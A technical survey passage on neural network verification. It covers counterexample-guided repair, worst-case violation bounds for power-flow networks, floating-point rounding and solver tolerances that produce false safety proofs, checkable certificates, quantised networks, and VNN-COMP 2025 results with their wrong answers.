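SpecRepair, a repair tool by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, trains on individual bad inputs instead of sets. It repeatedly searches for counterexamples with the satisfaction function and retrains the network with a penalty for each one, updating the penalty weights after each round. When the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier checks the network. If the verifier finds one that the search missed, retraining starts again.

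For the small network with the limit at 1.5, the search might find the input (1, 0), whose output of 2 adds an initial penalty of 0.5. Training could lower that output but leave the output at (1, 1) at 2, which the next search would have to find. Chung and Kousik warn that methods of this kind can get stuck in a loop where correcting some inputs breaks others. SpecRepair stops after a fixed number of repair steps, so it may not produce a safe network.

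The final verification provides the safety guarantee, and the tool usually needs to run it only once. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that repaired networks keep their classification accuracy on ACAS Xu and two image-classification benchmarks.

### Choosing a network and setting a reserve

Researchers have used worst-case figures to choose between networks. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried several weightings of their penalties and kept the networks with the lowest worst-case generator violation. They note that this choice worsened average performance in some cases, most clearly on the 162-bus grid.

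Choosing between networks by their worst-case violation is straightforward when a MILP gives the exact value, but certified upper bounds can mislead. On the 57-bus grid, the upper bound on generator violation is 0.73 pu for the penalised voltage network of Giraud and colleagues and 1.31 pu for their penalised power network. In the test scenarios, however, the voltage network broke the limit by up to 0.30 pu, while the power network never broke it. Either network could therefore have the larger worst-case violation. To prove that one network has the smaller worst-case violation, we would need to show that its upper bound is below a violation the other network actually produces.

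An engineering reserve would leave room for the violation instead of eliminating it. If a network can overload a 500 MW line by at most 20 MW, one could retrain it with a limit of 480 MW. The retrained network has its own worst case, which has to be calculated against the real limit of 500 MW. None of the three power-flow studies sets such a reserve, and all three use benchmark grids rather than operating ones. Whether a reserve is practical depends on the size of the violation. In the 2020 results, the worst generator violation is less than 1 per cent of maximum demand on the 9-bus grid, but almost 24 per cent on the 118-bus grid.

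Giraud and colleagues suggest clamping each generator's setting to its limits. This deals with the generator violations, although other generators then have to make up the difference. Clamping doesn't work for voltages and line flows because operators can't set them directly, so these need stronger guarantees.

The closest thing to a tested safety margin is a narrower input range. Venzke and colleagues trained networks on loads between 60 and 100 per cent of their maximum. When they restricted the loads to between 68 and 92 per cent, every worst-case figure on three of the grids fell below a fifth of its original value. Giraud and colleagues repeated the test for AC power flow. Narrowing the range by up to 20 percentage points at each end brought nearly all of the power networks' certified violations close to zero, but those of the voltage networks stayed large because the bounds remained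 loose.

Venzke and colleagues conclude that one can train a network on a wider range of demand than it will face in use. Their experiment kept the training range fixed and narrowed the range in use. Widening the training range may be harder, because the DC problem often has no solution for loads above 100 per cent, which would leave the network without correct answers to learn from. They had excluded such loads for this reason.

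## How far can the reported number be trusted?

The proofs behind certified bounds assume exact arithmetic, but most verifiers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00000024 apart. A large network's output can depend on millions of rounded operations.

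### When rounding hides a violation

An example with fewer digits makes the problem visible. Add a third neuron, ReLU(x1), to the small network and multiply the output by 0.834. At the worst input, (1, 0), each neuron contributes 0.834, so the output is 2.502 and exceeds the limit of 2.5. Now suppose that a computer rounds each contribution to two decimals:

| Rounding | Each contribution | Output | Violation |
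|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.834 | 2.502 | +0.002 |
| To the nearest | 0.83 | 2.49 | −0.01 |
| Always up | 0.84 | 2.52 | +0.02 |

Rounding to the nearest hundredth can cause an error of up to 0.005 per neuron, or 0.015 in total. The computed margin of 0.01 is smaller than that, so it does not prove that the true margin is positive.

The error also grows with the size of the numbers inside the network. Suppose an extra neuron adds 100,000,000 to the original small network's output and the final layer subtracts it again. This changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but single-precision numbers of that size are 8 apart, so 100,000,002 is rounded to 100,000,000 and the network outputs 0 instead of 2. With the limit at 1.5, a verifier that calculates this way would report v* as −1.5 when its exact value is +0.5.

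MILP solvers also have tolerances. Suppose a solver accepts 0.00001 as close enough to 0 for a 0-or-1 variable q. In the small network, the constraint h ≤ 2·q then lets an inactive neuron output 0.00002. If the encoding uses a constant M of 100,000 instead of 2, the same neuron can output 1. This error raises the computed maximum, so it leads to false alarms. A false proof can result if the solver wrongly discards a case. It can also result if the solver stops slightly early and someone reports the best solution found as the maximum instead of the correct number, the solver's upper bound.

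### Unsafe networks that verifiers called safe

In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested four established verifiers and their own tool, JET, on nine networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers. They switched off the attacks that verifiers often use to find counterexamples before attempting a proof. α,β-CROWN on a CPU and PyRAT on a GPU both declared the same two unsafe networks safe.

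The nine networks come from a set of 100 that α,β-CROWN had solved without error in VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN used attacks and a MILP solver in the competition. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding but do not trace them to particular operations. Nine networks are also a small sample.

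These puzzles are unusually sensitive to rounding. A counterexample needs a second output of at most 0, but the construction never makes that output negative. Even the worst input therefore reaches only the boundary of the unsafe set, so v* is exactly 0 and a tiny error can reverse the result. If a verifier reported its bound as −0.0000001 instead of "safe", a user could see how fragile the proof was.

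Some numerical errors are too small to matter in practice. Tsao and Talbot also gave the MILP solver Gurobi six equations with sines and cosines, and its solution fell outside ranges that a rigorous solver had guaranteed, by about 0.00000000000003. This shows that Gurobi's answers carry no guarantee, but few margins are that small.

### Rounding outwards

Outward rounding prevents the false proofs by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The computed interval then always contains the exact result, as in the last row of the table above.

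Rounding outwards is slow, however. PyRAT does it on ordinary processors, but has to keep switching the processor's rounding mode, and with outward rounding on it solved only one of the nine puzzles within five minutes. Its graphics-processor version relies on PyTorch, a software library that offers no control over rounding. JET rounds outwards on both kinds of processor and gave no wrong answers, but it solved only two of the nine.

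Another option is to calculate a limit on the total rounding error and require the certified violation to be below the negative of that limit. In the three-neuron example, the computed violation would have to be below −0.015.

Outward rounding keeps the bound valid for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network also rounds, so its output can fall outside that bound. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differs from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), so two devices that add the same numbers in a different order can produce different outputs. The bound must therefore allow for rounding on the device that will run the network as well as on the computer that verified it.

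### Certificates that a second program can check

A proof certificate lets people check a bound with a short, simple program, so they don't have to trust the verifier that found it. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a certificate that lists one nonnegative multiplier for each linear inequality in the proof. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results and compares the total with the claimed bound. It uses exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the result.

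For the small network, the two triangles and the input range give three inequalities:

- h1 − x1/2 − x2/2 ≤ 1
- h2 − x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 1
- x1 ≤ 1

Multiplying each of the three inequalities by 1 and adding them gives h1 + h2 ≤ 3, so these multipliers certify that the output never exceeds 3.

A Farkas certificate instead proves that no unsafe output exists, by deriving a contradiction. If outputs of 3.5 or more are unsafe, the unsafe condition is −h1 − h2 ≤ −3.5. Adding it to the total above gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. Because the unsafe condition has the multiplier 1, −0.5 is also a certified upper bound on v*. A verifier that produces such a certificate for a yes-or-no answer could therefore report a margin too, without extra computation.

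After branch and bound, every remaining case needs its own certificate. The small network with the limit at 2.5 has three such cases. The checker must confirm that the cases cover the whole input set, that the inequalities describe the network, and that the neuron ranges used to draw the triangles are correct.

Multipliers from a floating-point solver may be slightly wrong but can still give a valid bound. If the third multiplier is 0.99 instead of 1, the total becomes h1 + h2 ≤ 2.99 + 0.01·x1, which is still at most 3. Gokavarapu requires the coefficients to match exactly, so a verifier would have to repair the multipliers first. The paper proves that the checks are sound and outlines experiments, but reports no results from them.

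### When the deployed network is a different one

Devices with little memory or power often run a quantised copy of a network, which stores numbers with only a few bits. With F fractional bits, each number is rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/2^F, and numbers outside the representable range are replaced by the nearest end of that range. A proof about the original network doesn't automatically cover the copy. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) criticises solvers that ignore such limits and cites earlier work by Jia and Rinard on the severe consequences of doing so.

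Suppose we multiply the small network's output by 1.15 and set the limit at 2.4. The largest output is 2.3, so v* is −0.1. Quantising only the factor 1.15 gives:

| Fractional bits | Stored factor | Largest change in the output | −0.1 plus that change | True v* of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 1.125 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| 6 | 1.15625 | 0.0125 | −0.0875 | −0.0875 |

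With two fractional bits, the copy is unsafe even though the original network is safe. In every row, the original network's violation plus the largest change is a valid upper bound on the copy's violation. With four bits, this bound is higher than the actual violation because rounding lowers the output.

The same addition works when a score combines several outputs. If quantisation changes each output by at most ε, a score aᵀy − d can rise by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. For example, y1 − y2 can rise by at most 2ε.

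*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) proves such an ε for networks whose weights and neuron outputs are both quantised. In its worked example, a tiny network with 4-bit numbers, the largest error over a small input region is 0.067. It would be 0.044 if only the weights were quantised, so a method that ignores the rounding of neuron outputs would understate the error.

Bounding the error by subtracting the two networks' output ranges can greatly overstate it. In the two-bit example above, the ranges are 0 to 2.3 and 0 to 2.5, which allows a difference of up to 2.5 when the true maximum is 0.2. QEBVerif gets a bound by tracking the difference between the networks layer by layer. If that bound isn't tight enough to prove that the error stays within the chosen ε, the tool encodes both networks in one MILP. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons,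 using 4 to 10 bits for weights and neuron outputs, and found that the computed error shrinks as the number of bits grows.

QEBVerif compares the networks only at quantised inputs, so adding ε to a violation bound requires that bound to cover those inputs, including any that rounding moves to the edge of the input set. For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds the error only in the predicted class's output. That class's lead over another also depends on the error in the other class's output, which needs its own bound.

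Engineers can also verify the quantised network directly, which avoids the addition. Alsmann and colleagues prove that, at a fixed precision and with linear requirements, this problem is NP-complete, as it is for exact networks. An earlier result shows that verifying quantised networks can be even harder when the requirements concern individual bits and the precision is given as part of the problem.

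Sometimes the verified network differs from the original in more than precision. One VNN-COMP problem set concerns networks that look up database entries. The original system uses a tree of small networks, but that structure was inconvenient for verifiers, so the proposers trained a single larger network for the competition. Without a bound on the difference between the two, a proof about the single network guarantees nothing about the tree.

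### What verifiers could decide in 2025

Every VNN-COMP problem is a yes-or-no question, so the results measure how often tools reach a verdict, not how tightly they can bound v*. Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the regular track and left 4.6 per cent undecided. In the extended track, whose problem sets had less support from participants, it solved 606 of 749 and left 19 per cent undecided.

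The regular total is flattering, because 1,080 of its problems concern two sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases) each. Without them, the undecided share rises to 7.7 per cent. It also varies greatly between problem sets:

| Problem set | Parameters | Problems | Left undecided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 0% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 0% |
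| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 37.5% |
| AC power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 8.7% |
| CIFAR100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 12.5% |
| VGGNet-16 images | 138 million | 18 | 0% |

The number of parameters doesn't determine how hard a problem is. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGGNet-16, the largest network, though some of these problems allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left 75 of their 200 problems undecided, with a time limit of 100 seconds per problem. The proposers had already removed problems that a simple bounding method could solve or for which an attack found a counterexample. They had also removed the easiest CIFAR100 problems. The shares of undecided problems therefore apply to difficult cases rather than typical images.

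The power-flow problems come closest to requiring v*. The task in each one is to determine whether the network's worst violation of a constraint, such as a line's capacity, stays within a set tolerance. Finding the size of the worst violation would take a binary search on that tolerance.

*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the 2026 competition's results for presentation in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July. No report on them appears to have been published by early October; the 2025 report came out five months after its event.

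### Wrong answers in the competition

In VNN-COMP, a tool that reports "unsafe" must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. In 2025 they found that the same input could break a requirement on one computer but not on another, because of rounding. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that miss the unsafe set by up to 0.000001. The regular track produced these counts of wrong answers, including "unsafe" answers without a valid counterexample:

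| Tool | No tolerance | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox accounts for almost 90 per cent of the errors under either rule. It relies on sampling and local optimisation, and its developer describes its "safe" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

The other errors are more worrying because some come from tools that aim for proofs. One problem set has 50 problems, all with counterexamples, some of them deliberately hidden, so "unsafe" is always the right answer. CORA reported 18 of them as safe, and NeuralSAT reported 12. Without the tolerance, the scoring awarded points for all 30 answers. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using known answers in future competitions.

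On the CIFAR100 problems, NNV classified 190 of the 200 as safe and got the highest score without a tolerance. But α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so their results must conflict on at least 19. With the tolerance, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong, and its score fell to zero. NNV's developers mention that one of its methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these answers.

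The effect of such a small tolerance suggests that many counterexamples lie almost exactly on the edge of the unsafe set. v* may still be well above zero, since a yes-or-no verifier can stop at the first violation it finds. A search for the largest violation could often return an input whose output is unsafe on any computer. Kaulen and colleagues call for research on counterexamples that hold across different hardware, but they don't specifically call for maximising the violation.

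The counts may also be too low. The competition accepts a "safe" answer unless a valid counterexample contradicts it, so an error goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Requiring certificates for "safe" answers would catch such errors, and the organisers name this as a longer-term goal.

### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

Even a perfect calculation can't correct a badly chosen input set or unsafe set. With the limit at 2.5, the small network's v* of −0.5 was calculated for inputs that both stay between −1 and 1. If a sensor can deliver x1 = 1.3, the output reaches 2.6 and the true worst violation is at least +0.1.

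A numerical margin helps more than a yes-or-no verdict when inputs can fall outside the analyzed set. The small network's Lipschitz constant of 2 also holds outside the square, so a margin of 0.5 covers any input up to 0.25 outside it. A monitor can also check each input while the system runs and switch to a backup if the input falls outside the analyzed set.

Some of the competition's input sets poorly represent the hazards behind them. One set of problems tests whether an image classifier still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves, but the permitted movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of these 100 problems safe, but those proofs are little evidence that the classifier would be reliable on a robot that moves normally.

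The sentence classifiers are meant to recognise, among other things, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns several rewordings of a sentence into lists of numbers, and the input set is the smallest box that contains them all. A rewording that wasn't included may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, and a violation at such a point may be harmless. The proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces its inputs.

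In another problem set, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. A second network generates the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. This reduces the input set to four dimensions, and six of the seven tools solved all 60 problems. But the proof doesn't cover real images that the generator can't produce, perhaps because of unusual weather.

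### What aviation approval might require

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, contributed a problem set meant to represent future avionics. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings. Collins describes checking correctness and robustness as a crucial step towards showing that a learned component has no unintended functions, and connects this to approval by certification authorities. It cites a 2023 report on formal methods for learned components that it wrote with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

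The company proposed three kinds of requirement. Robustness requirements let between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5 to 40 per cent. Monotonicity requirements say that the estimate must move in the right direction when the inputs shift by 5 to 20 per cent. "If-then" requirements set a range for the estimated life when the inputs lie in given ranges. Six of the seven tools solved all 62 problems.

All three requirements are yes-or-no, and none sets a minimum margin. They don't show whether EASA's guidance, or the joint standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, would accept or require a certified margin as evidence. A margin would be easy to interpret for at least the "if-then" requirements, because it would have the same unit as the estimated life and an assessor could compare it directly with the time between inspections.
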